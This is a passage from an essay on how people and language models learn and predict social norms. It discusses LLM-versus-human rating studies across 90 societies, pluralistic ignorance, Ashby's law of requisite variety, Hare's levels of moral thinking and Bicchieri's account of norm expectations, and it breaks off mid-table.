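Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) took the 37 behaviours in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* from a brainstorming session, earlier research, and a 1970s study in which students kept diaries for a day. They left out clearly obligatory behaviours, so the ratings provide a lot of information about what people may do but very little about what they must do. A language model could therefore predict every rating without any information about obligations, such as when people have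 to keep a promise.

The 2023 article also suggests why manners are fairly predictable. Americans tended to rate behaviours as less appropriate if they were loud or aggressive or took up space, and as more appropriate if they were pleasant for the person doing them. Fighting had the lowest average rating, 0.71. Laughing was nearly as loud as arguing but averaged 6.82, compared with 2.21 for arguing, presumably because it is less aggressive and more fun. Someone who remembered only these properties would have a rough summary of many norms, a kind of lossy compression.

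These researchers had published those average ratings before the four language models came out, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. Large errors, such as the one about waving to a friend, suggest that the models hadn't simply memorized the ratings, but the ratings may still have helped.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers more serious questions. It used 144 scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from extremely immoral to extremely moral, and 38 survey questions about family and gender roles from 32 countries. Half of the scenarios were new versions of older ones that a language model was unlikely to have seen before. They changed details such as how much harm someone did or whether they meant to do it.

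An average can be especially misleading for moral questions. If half of a society rates an act at −4 and the other half at 4, the average is 0, or morally neutral, though nobody gave that rating. Dillion and colleagues therefore also tested whether language models could predict how much people disagree. Researchers often ask a language model the same question many times and treat the answers as coming from different people, but these answers vary too little. Dillion and colleagues got closer to the real range of opinions by asking directly for the standard deviation or for the share of people who would choose each answer. The language models predicted disagreement fairly well, but they were poor at identifying which of their own estimates were wrong.

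Critics had found that small changes in wording caused language models to make mistakes, which might mean that the models react to familiar phrases rather than to what happens in a story. Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the critics' sentences would confuse anyone, such as one in which somebody "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They found that language models agreed with people more when people found the scenarios clear. This answers part of the objection, but a language model that is reliable only in clear cases will be less useful in unclear ones, which is when people most want advice.

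### Ninety societies

All 555 participants in the first study were American. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 journal article by the same group, again found that language models beat most Americans at this task. The models were much less accurate for other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 cases on a six-point scale.

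GPT-5 beat 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, but in this one it beat 55% of respondents, averaged over the societies. Among newer language models, GPT-5.4 beat 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 82%. Results varied widely between societies. GPT-5.4 beat 92% of respondents in one and 2% in another. Eriksson and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the language models, because only some of them reasoned before answering.

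Within a society, the language models predicted well which behaviours people find more appropriate than others, but they were much worse at predicting how societies differ. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as people's ratings did. Eriksson and colleagues compared the estimates with the ratings across societies, one case at a time, and found an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar.

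Asking the four language models in the local language helped a little. But none of them detected how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ, whether asked in English or Arabic, so a family moving from Algiers to Riyadh would have got no useful advice from them about what to do differently. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States.

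The language models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. For 26 societies, Eriksson and colleagues could compare the survey with one from about 20 years earlier. The models correctly estimated whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable in 46% to 65% of cases. Always guessing "more acceptable" would have been correct in 56%.

One weakness of the survey is that about 70% of respondents were students and none of the samples represented a whole country. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates, so the choice of respondents probably doesn't explain most of its difficulty.

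### Giving a view and predicting other people's

The comparison between people and language models is uneven because people gave their own ratings, while the models tried to predict the average rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, so the participants were in effect estimating the average too. This is plausible for some cases, such as fighting in church. But a retired librarian who hates noise may know that most people mind it less. If a survey asks her how appropriate it is to whistle on a bus, she has no reason to give their answer instead of her own. If it asked her to predict the average, she could correct for her own strictness. Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people and language models the same prediction task in future research.

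In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked people and language models the same questions, about common sense rather than manners. They used 4,407 statements, including facts, opinions and proverbs, and asked whether the respondent agreed with each one and whether most other people would. Each of 2,046 people judged 50 statements, and each of 35 language models judged all 4,407.

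A respondent's score combines how often they side with the majority and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. It is the square root of the two rates multiplied together, so someone who sides with the majority 64% of the time and predicts its view correctly 81% of the time scores 72%. Of the 35 language models, 25 scored lower than the median person, and the best beat only 64.5% of people.

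This seems to contradict the study of manners because the two measure different things. Most of the 35 language models were older, and their own opinions counted towards the score. The yes-or-no format also helps people. Of 21 people who judged the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. All 12 matched the majority, although each was 0.43 away from the average verdict of 0.57. A typical person can match the majority model on many questions while being far from the average verdict on nearly all of them.

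Economists have another way of getting people to predict each other, which Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate an act is and earn money if they choose the most common answer. This gives them a reason to report what they think others will say rather than their own opinion. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used this method with 1,153 people in Britain, who judged 11 ways one person could divide £10 with another. Everyone got 75p for taking part and could earn another 50p by matching the most common answer to a randomly selected question.

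Some participants judged divisions made by a person, and others judged divisions made by a language model acting for a person. Participants rated the language model's divisions as less appropriate on average, but the most common rating was the same for both. Someone who has learnt the average rating may therefore be wrong about the most common one, and vice versa.

Someone can predict a norm without accepting it, like the anthropologist who reported the trustees' views, and even without understanding it. A schoolboy who memorized all 555 averages would make no errors on them, but he couldn't use the list to judge a case that isn't on it, such as knitting at a job interview. If the survey's results weren't in their training data, the language models must have learnt something more general than a list. But a correct estimate of how Americans rate mumbling at the movies doesn't show whether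 the model relied on people's reason, which is to avoid disturbing others, or on some other pattern in the text.

### When most people are wrong about most people

People can misjudge their own society even when they try to predict it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but believe that most of the others don't.

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It asked them whether they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would. About 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. Part of the gap could arise because it is easier to promise money in a survey than to pay it, and respondents may have been guessing how many others would actually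 pay.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 young married men in Riyadh. In groups of about 30, the men said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had agreed. About 87% agreed, but most of the men guessed too low, even though they could earn money for accuracy. Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true figure. Afterwards, 32% of this half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

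Krupka and Weber's method could hide this kind of mistake. If every man expected the others to call it inappropriate for a wife to work, each would earn his bonus by giving that answer, and the researchers would record a norm that few of the men supported. Language models could make a similar mistake if they learn mostly from what people are willing to say in public.

Most of the men in Riyadh agreed with the majority about women's work without knowing it. If they had adopted the view they thought most people held, they would have moved away from the majority's actual view.

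## How much of society's model a person needs in order to act well

None of the 555 Americans in the survey of manners came as close to the average view as GPT-4.5 did, yet most people get through a bus ride or a job interview without offending anyone. Acting acceptably seems to take much less than an accurate copy of everyone's views. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, helps explain how much less.

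### Sixty-four households and eight amounts

Suppose that 64 households have to pay for a new church roof. Based on income, children and illness, each household's fair share is a different whole number of pounds, from £1 to £64. Nora, the treasurer, can't keep track of 64 amounts, so she uses only the eight multiples of £8 up to £64 and charges each household the lowest one that covers its fair share. This produces eight different overpayments, ranging from nothing for a household that should pay £8 to £7 for one that should pay £1.

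No other set of eight amounts would have produced fewer than eight results. At least eight households have to be charged the same amount, and because their fair shares all differ, the error is different for each one.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the general form of this in 1956, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and called it the law of requisite variety. He imagines a game on a table of letters. One player, D, causes a disturbance by choosing a row. The other, R, sees the row and responds by choosing a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. If no letter appears twice in the same column, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes, however well R plays. Measured in bits, the rule is

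variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Nora faces 64 kinds of situation (6 bits) and has eight responses (3 bits), so at least eight different outcomes (3 bits) remain. She would need 64 amounts to charge everyone correctly.

The law concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how good they are. Nora could use £4, £12 and so on up to £60, and charge each household the nearest amount. There would still be eight outcomes, but the average error would fall from £3.50 to £2. She could also overcharge every household by exactly £100, which would produce only one outcome, but a very unfair one. Ashby assumes throughout his book that outside considerations have already settled the goal. Nora therefore can't use his law to work out what a fair share is, but once she knows, she can use it to work out how many different responses she needs.

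Extra responses help only if they depend on the situation. Ashby also states the law in terms of entropy, where H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R given D).

The last term is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the situation. If Nora drew one of her eight amounts from a hat for each household, H(R) and the last term would both be 3 bits. They would cancel out, so having eight amounts would reduce the variety of outcomes no more than having one. How far she can reduce that variety depends on how much her response reflects about the household.

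### Situations that call for the same act

The simple form of the law assumes that different situations produce different outcomes under the same response. Suppose instead that the 64 households fall into eight income groups of eight, and everyone in a group ought to pay the same amount. Eight amounts are then enough to charge everyone correctly. Ashby covers such cases by letting each outcome appear k times in a column, which lowers the minimum by log₂ k bits. With k = 8, the minimum is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits, or one outcome.

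In many moral situations, a person can act well without distinguishing every possible case. The facts on a ward can combine in a huge number of ways, but a nurse deciding whether to answer a relative only needs to sort them into two classes, those where answering is right and those where it isn't. Some responses suit nearly every case. Asking the patient first works whether she wants her brother to know everything or nothing, because the nurse learns her wishes from her reply.

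Ashby compares two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell blocks both bites and blows, whereas a fencer has to watch his opponent and answer each thrust with a different parry. A precaution such as locking up a gun works like the shell, since it protects people from many dangers that the owner hasn't thought of. Comforting a grieving friend is more like fencing, because the right response depends on what the friend says and does.

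Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that, contrary to a common claim, a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. Some disturbances die out by themselves, which engineers call buffering. A bacterium looking for food can only move about randomly more often or less often, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Societies have buffers too. Friends forgive a clumsy remark, and a shop takes back the wrong present, so a person can get many small things wrong without lasting harm.

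However, a person who has only a few acts to choose from may still need to know a lot. Nora has to find out which income group each household belongs to, which could take an afternoon of questions about debts and sick relatives. The nurse chooses between only two acts, but she may have to know the patient well to tell whether "whatever you think best" is an objection.

### Whether a good regulator needs a model

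Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove the stronger claim that anything that controls a system as well as possible must contain a model of it. This would make some kind of copy unavoidable. They hoped the result would show brain scientists what to look for, since the brain regulates its owner's chances of survival.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that whenever a certain household comes up, Nora tosses a coin to choose between £8 and £16, and the two amounts lead to different outcomes. If she always chose the amount whose outcome was already more common across the parish, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would be lower, so tossing the coin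 can't be optimal. An optimal regulator may choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of those without changing the outcomes. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, although these are unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes the same criticism of the word "every" in that title.

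John Wentworth makes a more basic objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He says the paper's claim is false if "model" has its usual meaning of a reconstruction of a system's parts and how they fit together. He adds that the paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. Nora, for example, could inherit a list of names and amounts from the last treasurer and charge everyone correctly without knowing anyone's income or why the amounts differ.

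The rule can even be the same for every situation. A school cook who gives every child a meal without meat, milk or nuts may never need to know who has an allergy. The 2025 paper defines "model" differently and proves a different theorem, that every good regulator has a model. Its definition covers cases like the cook's by allowing the model to be trivial.

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) lists nine requirements for a person, machine or institution to behave ethically and effectively. One is a sufficiently accurate model of what the person, machine or institution regulates, which the paper bases on Conant and Ashby's theorem. But the theorem requires only that a person's acts vary with the differences that matter. She doesn't need to know why they matter or what the rest of society thinks, though an accurate model is often useful.

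Conant and Ashby also explain why it helps to recognize a situation before anything goes wrong. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. Usually, though, the nerves in its skin detect the cold air earlier, and the blood never cools. A guest who learns a family's customs only from their frowns is like a cow without those nerves, because he learns nothing until he offends someone. Ashby points out that learning from errors can still be very useful, since small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones.

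### Grouping people who need different things

A person who is free to ignore differences that don't matter risks ignoring some that do. Kanwal and colleagues, whose formula for the effort of moral thinking includes a tradeoff between breadth and depth, also measure the loss from ignoring too much.

To save effort, an agent can merge some of the beings in their moral network into groups. The simpler network, G, has a breadth of

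b(G) = |V| + |E|,

where |V| counts the points that remain and |E| the links. Merging leaves more of the budget for looking ahead, but the agent then has to treat everyone in a group alike at every step.

The true value of a course of action is the welfare it produces over time,

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …,

where U₀ is the total welfare at the start, U₁ the welfare one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. Moral regret is the true value of the best course of action minus the true value of the one the agent chooses.

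Suppose Petra organizes visits to old people during a heatwave. A visit would do Ivo, who is frail, 5 units of good and Jana, who is lonely, 3 units. It would do Karel 4 units of harm, because strangers at the door frighten him. If Petra can tell the three apart, she sends visitors only to Ivo and Jana, for a total of 8. If her list identifies them only as "residents over 80", she has to visit all of them, for a total of 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, or none, for a total of 0. She visits everyone, and her regret is 8 − 4 = 4. Thinking harder about the consequences wouldn't help, because she can't carry out the best plan with that list. But she could group Ivo with Jana without adding any regret, because both need a visit.

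The same is true of the moderator dealing with the extremists, the moderates and the connector. Her full network has five points and six links, so its breadth is 11. If she merges the extremists into one group and the moderates into another, and counts the link inside each group as a link from the group to itself, the breadth falls to 7. She can still choose the best option, which is to punish the extremists alone, so she loses nothing. If she also merges the connector with the extremists, the breadth falls to 5 and her regret rises to about 0.322, however far ahead she looks.

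In these calculations, Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how everyone's welfare works and how each action will affect it, so that they can isolate the loss from limited breadth and depth. A real Petra may also be wrong about Karel, who might only be shy.

### Same values, different verdicts

Kanwal and colleagues argue that people with the same values can disagree because they use their limited resources differently. Their example of a moderator shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including each point or link takes 12 units of effort and following it for one step takes 1 more. Two moderators have 154 units each.

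| | Points and links | Steps ahead | Effort | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all five people separate | 11 | 2 | 11 × 12 + 11 × 2 = 154 | Punish the extremists and the connector |
| Merges the extremists, and merges the moderates | 7 | 10 | 7 × 12 + 7 × 10 = 154 | Punish only the extremists |

They have the same values, the same facts and the same budget, and they still disagree about whether to punish the connector.

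This is a better explanation of how such a disagreement can begin than of why it would last. If the two moderators compared their reasoning, the first would discover that she had stopped reasoning just before she reached the backlash, and she would probably change her mind. For the disagreement to last, they must be unable to check each other's work or to tell whose shortcuts do less damage. That is often true of arguments about taxes or prisons, where nobody can calculate the regret. It is less plausible for arguments that have lasted for centuries among people with plenty of time to think.

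Kanwal and colleagues also assume that everyone is trying to approximate one fixed standard. They say they aren't defending any particular values, and they accept that people can disagree about welfare itself. But they treat the main ethical theories as different ways to save mental effort. In what they call caricatures, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person, consider a few people in great depth. Deontologists rule out some acts in advance. Care ethicists concentrate on the people around them, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits without looking ahead.

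Some of these theories would conflict even if thinking took no time or effort. Suppose one plan gives Ivo 10 units of welfare and Jana 1, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian formula adds up the welfare and ranks the first plan higher, by 11 to 8. The contractualist formula compares the welfare of the worst-off person under each plan and ranks the second higher, by 4 to 1. More thinking won't reconcile these rankings, because the formulas calculate different quantities. A deontologist could similarly say that lying is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, rather than because a ban on lying saves time.

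The standard also has to specify who counts. Gaus's opponents of abortion include the embryo in the network and many of their critics leave it out, but neither side makes its choice to save effort. Even the moderator's small problem contains debatable values. Its welfare formula treats disagreement between linked people as bad in itself, and it sets γ at 0.9, so welfare ten steps away counts for about a third as much as welfare now. Someone who thought disagreement was healthy, or that future people matter as much as present ones, would reject the formula before calculating anything.

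The claim is therefore best limited to people who already share a standard. Within a family, a hospital or a church, some disagreements that look like conflicts of values probably arise because one person considers more people and another looks further ahead.

### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

A person with trained habits can act well without looking ahead because she did much of the looking ahead while learning them. Other people, including people long dead, can also do it for her. Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argues that people succeed by following rules that they often can't state and whose reasons they don't know. In his account, the rules survived because groups that followed them did better than others. Such a rule works like a summary of many generations' experience that keeps what to do but leaves out the cases that produced it.

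In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root crop that can poison people with cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the solids from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness. A woman who only boiled the roots would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, because slow poisoning takes years to show. She does better to copy her mother than to rely on her own experience.

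In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested in a laboratory whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it better. Participants tried to make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track by moving a weight along each spoke. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person saw the last two wheels and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at judging which of two new wheels would be faster.

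In other chains, people could also leave the next person a written theory of how the wheel worked. Understanding didn't improve in these chains either. Someone who inherited a theory about one cause of speed tended to concentrate on that cause and neglect the other. If this is also true of moral rules, a child may be less able to improve a rule that a parent passes on with a bad explanation than one passed on with no explanation.

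The comparison with morality has a serious weakness. Every participant learned how fast each wheel had gone, so they could easily spot and discard a bad change. Nobody gets a similar measurement for a rule about who may speak at a funeral or how much a widow should inherit. Manioc is in between, since the harm is slow but eventually falls on the families who prepare it badly. Many moral rules, however, harm people other than those who decide whether to keep them.

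A rule can therefore survive because it suits the powerful. Hayek accepts that legislation sometimes needs to correct law that grew out of custom, partly because the judges who developed it often came from a single class. He mentions the law on landlords and tenants and on creditors and debtors. A tenant who assumed that every old rule must contain wisdom might be obeying one that survived because it suited landlords.

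Rules can also outlast the conditions that made them useful. A village that banned outdoor fires when its roofs were thatched may still enforce the ban after every roof has been tiled. If the villagers have all forgotten the reason for the ban, they won't notice that it no longer applies. A rule may even survive when few people support it, as long as they misjudge one another's views as the married men in Riyadh did.

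Hayek thinks people can criticize a rule only from within a system of rules, by asking how well it fits with the others. This test would show that the ban on fires was inconsistent if the village already allowed equally dangerous barbecues. It works less well when several rules favour the same people, because a rule that favours landlords will fit with others that do. A follower who can't discover a rule's purpose can at least ask whom it burdens and whether they had any say in it. The women who soak manioc eat it themselves, which is some reason to trust them.

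### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare described how people could rely on simple rules most of the time and still be able to question them. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles they learnt through upbringing and experience, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. At the critical level, they examine the facts in detail to settle conflicts between these principles and decide which are worth teaching.

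Hare imagined two extreme characters, whom he called the archangel and the prole. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, so he can work out what to do from scratch each time. The prole can't think critically at all and has to live by intuitions he got from someone else. Real people are somewhere in between, and most are closer to one or the other depending on how tired they are.

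This can save a lot of time. Suppose a nurse makes 40 moral decisions in a shift and needs 20 minutes to think critically about each one. Thinking critically about all of them would take more than 13 hours, but doing so for only two would take 40 minutes. By doing this, she also avoids some of the bias that affects people with something to gain, since it is harder to invent an excuse for breaking a promise if she doesn't reconsider each time whether to keep it.

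However, she has to recognize which two decisions deserve the effort. If she could tell this only by thinking critically about all 40, she would save no effort. In practice she can rely on signs that are easier to spot, such as a conflict between two principles, a colleague's objection, or a case unlike any she has met. She will still miss a bad principle that everyone around her accepts, because nothing about it will seem unusual. Hare offers no general formula for when to switch levels, since the answer depends on how well a person can think and how far she can trust herself.

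Hare was a utilitarian, and his critical level works by weighing everyone's preferences. Arneson (2014), in *Rejecting the order of public reason*, argues that people who reject that standard also need separate levels. He suggests fundamental moral principles, public morality, informal social rules, and legally enforced rules and policies. A Kantian could believe that lying is always wrong and still have to decide whether the law should punish it.

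The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that one person can't comfortably think at both levels. Someone loyal to a friend doesn't regard her loyalty as a means to good results, and it might weaken if she did. This is a problem for Hare's explanation of why loyalty matters, but less so for someone who acts on loyalty most days and reconsiders when a friend asks her to hide a crime.

### Leaving part of the judgement to others

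The two levels can also belong to different people. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes that lawmakers resolve ethical dilemmas and that citizens and machines only obey the resulting laws. If lawmakers decided that anyone controlling a runaway train must minimize deaths, a signalman would need only to know that rule and count the people on each track, not to have a theory of when it is permissible to sacrifice one person for five.

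The proposal works best for situations that lawmakers can foresee and describe. If a rule lets the nurse tell a relative what he needs to know, she still has to judge what that is, because much of the relevant knowledge is available only on the spot. The 2020 paper also concedes that a law-abiding citizen or machine might obey evil laws, such as those of Nazi Germany. It leaves that problem to politics, but a citizen who has learnt only to obey is badly prepared to help solve it.

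An exercise in Ashby's book suggests why those at the top have to leave some judgement to others. A general faces ten divisions whose movements can vary by a million bits each per day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, so together they can send him 576,000 bits a day. This is less than 6% of the 10 million bits he would need to answer every movement individually. Unless most of the movements call for the same orders, he has to let his officers respond to what they see.

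Roles divide moral knowledge in a similar way. Suppose 64 kinds of moral problem arise in a hospital and each needs its own response. A person working alone would have to learn all 64 responses. If eight people in different roles split the problems equally, each would need to learn only eight responses, plus how to recognize the other 56 kinds and whom to call about them. A nurse doesn't need to know how to settle a dispute over a will, for example, but she should know to refer a patient's question about a will to a lawyer.

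This arrangement spares people a lot of learning, but it also creates gaps. Nobody was responsible for the excess phosphate in the lake until someone measured it. Most of the nurses in Wuhan thought delivering bad news was the physician's job. If the physician believes the decision belongs to the family, and the family expects the hospital to speak up if it really matters, each can follow a reasonable view of their own role while the patient is told nothing.

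## How people and artificial agents adjust to norms they know only in part

A nurse who joins a new ward can fit in long before she knows what her colleagues think about telling patients bad news. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account of social norms, she needs only two beliefs about her colleagues, and she can form both by watching and listening.

### Two expectations

In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso explain Bicchieri's view that people's preference for following a social norm depends on two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation about what other people do, and the second is a normative expectation about what other people think one ought to do. A nurse, for example, leaves bad news to the family because she believes that most nurses on the ward do so and that most of them think she should.

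Suppose she discovered that her colleagues had been telling patients privately all along. If she then started doing the same, she had been following a social norm. If she kept leaving the news to the family because she thought patients suffered less that way, she had been acting on her own moral conviction. Bicchieri regards moral rules as unconditional in this sense and compares them to brushing one's teeth, which works whether or not anyone else does it. Gaus disagrees about justice, because he thinks people can achieve just relations only together.

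Neither expectation requires the nurse to know anyone's reasons. She needs to know only what the people who matter to her do, not what the whole country does. Bicchieri calls these people the nurse's reference network, which on a ward may be a dozen colleagues.

### Three ditches out of a thousand

A small game shows how little people need to see to keep a rule going. Suppose 1,000 gardeners each have a stretch of ditch beside their plot. Clearing the leaves from it takes 3 units of effort and spares the next gardener flood damage equal to 5 units. If everybody clears, each gains 5 − 3 = 2. But each gardener saves 3 units by not clearing, whatever the others do, so if they all care only about themselves, nobody clears.

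Now suppose the gardeners have a norm of clearing leaves. A gardener who leaves hers feels 6 units of discomfort if the others clear theirs and think she should too, and none if they don't clear theirs. If she expects a share p of the others to clear, her expected discomfort is 6p. She therefore clears when 6p > 3, that is, when she expects more than half of them to clear.

She can't inspect 1,000 ditches. Each week she walks past three, not always the same ones, and clears her own if at least two of them are clear. One time in 20, a gardener does the opposite of what she intended, perhaps because she is ill or because her son clears the ditch without asking. If a share q left their leaves this week, the share who will leave them next week is

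0.05 + 0.9 × (3q² − 2q³).

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least two of the three ditches are full of leaves. If everyone clears at the start, q rises to about 0.06 and stays there. About 94% of the gardeners keep clearing every week, although none of them sees more than three ditches at a time.

If each gardener copied only one ditch, the share who leave their leaves would go from q to 0.05 + 0.9q and keep rising until it reached half. The rule would disappear because every slip would spread. A gardener who looks at three ditches can ignore a single slip.

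The same habit of local observation can also preserve a bad situation, because it can sustain a rule without helping anyone find a better one. If only 40% of the gardeners had cleared their ditches at the start, looking at three ditches would have brought the figure down to about 6%.

In a game called the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Gaus argues that self-interest can be enough to keep them there, but that a moral rule may make their cooperation more stable when people sometimes make mistakes.

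### When deeds and opinions conflict

The gardeners' two expectations always agree, so we cannot tell which one matters more. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) varied them separately using the dictator game, where one participant, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. They shifted the dictators' expectations towards either fairness or selfishness, so a dictator might believe, for example, that most others had kept the money but that most thought they should share it.

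When dictators in the dictator game believed that others did one thing but approved of another, their choices were predicted by what they thought others did. What they thought others approved of had no significant effect. If this also holds outside the laboratory, a city where most drivers visibly park on the pavement won't change their behaviour much by announcing that most residents disapprove.

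However, an experiment can miss a small effect, and a dictator has no reason to fear the other person's reaction. In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which the other person can refuse an offer and leave both with nothing. They changed players' normative expectations by varying what the players knew about the offers available. Players' behaviour and judgements of fairness changed with their beliefs about what one ought to do. Opinions may therefore matter more when the other person can respond, although neither experiment tested this directly.

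### Copying other people

People can correct wrong expectations in several ways, and imitation usually takes the least effort. A guest who doesn't know whether to take off his shoes can look at the host's feet. He learns what to do in this house without asking, but not why, or whether people with a bad back are exempt.

Imitation can also make a little evidence look like a lot. A new nurse who sees ten colleagues speak to patients' relatives before speaking to the patients may think all ten judged this to be right. If nine of them copied the first, she has evidence of only one person's judgement.

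People also tend to conclude that what is common is right. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* reports nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish behaviour was. Participants judged both kinds to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when they were rare. So as more gardeners neglect their ditches, the others may stop clearing their own and stop blaming anyone for the neglect. They might then fail to notice that the standard had slipped, because they would have lowered it themselves.

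### Approval and punishment

When people approve or disapprove of an act, they show others what they think of it as well as what they do themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. It calls a behaviour a norm if a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it.

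Sanctions range from a cold look to a prison sentence, and mild ones can make severe ones unnecessary. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated 100 artificial agents in an epidemic, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and a norm barred infected agents from public places. In one society, healthy agents could only force offenders into quarantine. In others, they could also warn offenders explicitly or hint at their disapproval. The agents treated a warning as half as serious as a punishment, and a hint as 30% as serious.

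Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of information about equal across the simulated societies. Societies whose agents used hints established norms faster, and their agents received fewer punishments and were more satisfied. But the agents were always honest and could interpret one another's signals. Real frowns are harder to interpret, and people can disapprove of something that didn't happen. Even in the simulation, a healthy agent looked ill to others 20% of the time.

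A worse failure occurs when people enforce a rule that few of them support. In a wine-tasting experiment that the sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy published in 2009, participants who had gone along with a group's opinion under pressure then publicly criticized the one person who disagreed with it. In another of their experiments, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic sincerely agreed with the group, so people who conform under pressure can criticize dissenters to appear sincere.

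Suppose all 20 members of a club privately dislike its rule that men must wear ties, but each criticizes anyone who comes without one to hide his own opinion. Every criticism gives the other 19 more evidence that the rule is popular. The more carefully a newcomer studies these sanctions, the more wrong he will be about what the members think. He will still be right about how to avoid criticism, so his conduct can match the practised rules even though his idea of the majority model is the opposite of the real one.

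### Asking

People who ask about a norm can choose whether to ask what others do or what they think. Xiao and Bicchieri, in *Words or deeds*, treat these as separate kinds of information that a person may want before deciding how to behave. In a group whose members all wear ties but hate them, a newcomer who asks only what people wear won't learn that they hate ties. A member who asks the others in private what they think of ties might find this out in an afternoon.

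People don't always answer honestly, especially if they think the person asking will repeat their answer. A question can also reveal something about the person who asks it. For example, if an employee asks whether anyone checks expenses, someone may become suspicious and start checking hers.

Even honest people can't always explain their norms. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't put into words in any standard way. Their example of an implicit norm is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. Most people notice when a stranger stands too close, but few could give the right distance in centimetres, and it would be different in a lift. A visitor will learn more by stepping closer and watching the other person's face than by asking.

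### Giving reasons

Hearing someone's reasons can correct a mistake that neither copying nor punishment would reveal. Suppose Alice sees Bella at the office without a mask during an epidemic and assumes she is careless. If Bella explains that masks give her eczema and that the office is well ventilated, Alice learns two facts she couldn't see. She can also now predict what Bella would do in other situations, for example that she would wear a mask on a crowded bus if her skin were better.

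But Bella may not want to discuss her skin at work. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) used a similar example to ask how much of a reason one needs to share. They simulated 200 agents who met at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital and decided whether to wear a mask. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. An agent accepted another's explanation if, given what it now knew, it would have made the same choice.

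The agents belonged to three kinds of society. In the first, they shared everything they knew about their situation. In the second, they shared the rule behind their decision, such as not wearing a mask with colleagues when there is no risk. In the third, which Tzeng and colleagues call Exanna, they shared their rules but left out private facts unrelated to their own values or the listener's.

| | Share everything | Share decision rules | Share reasons relevant to the values of those present (Exanna) |
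|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
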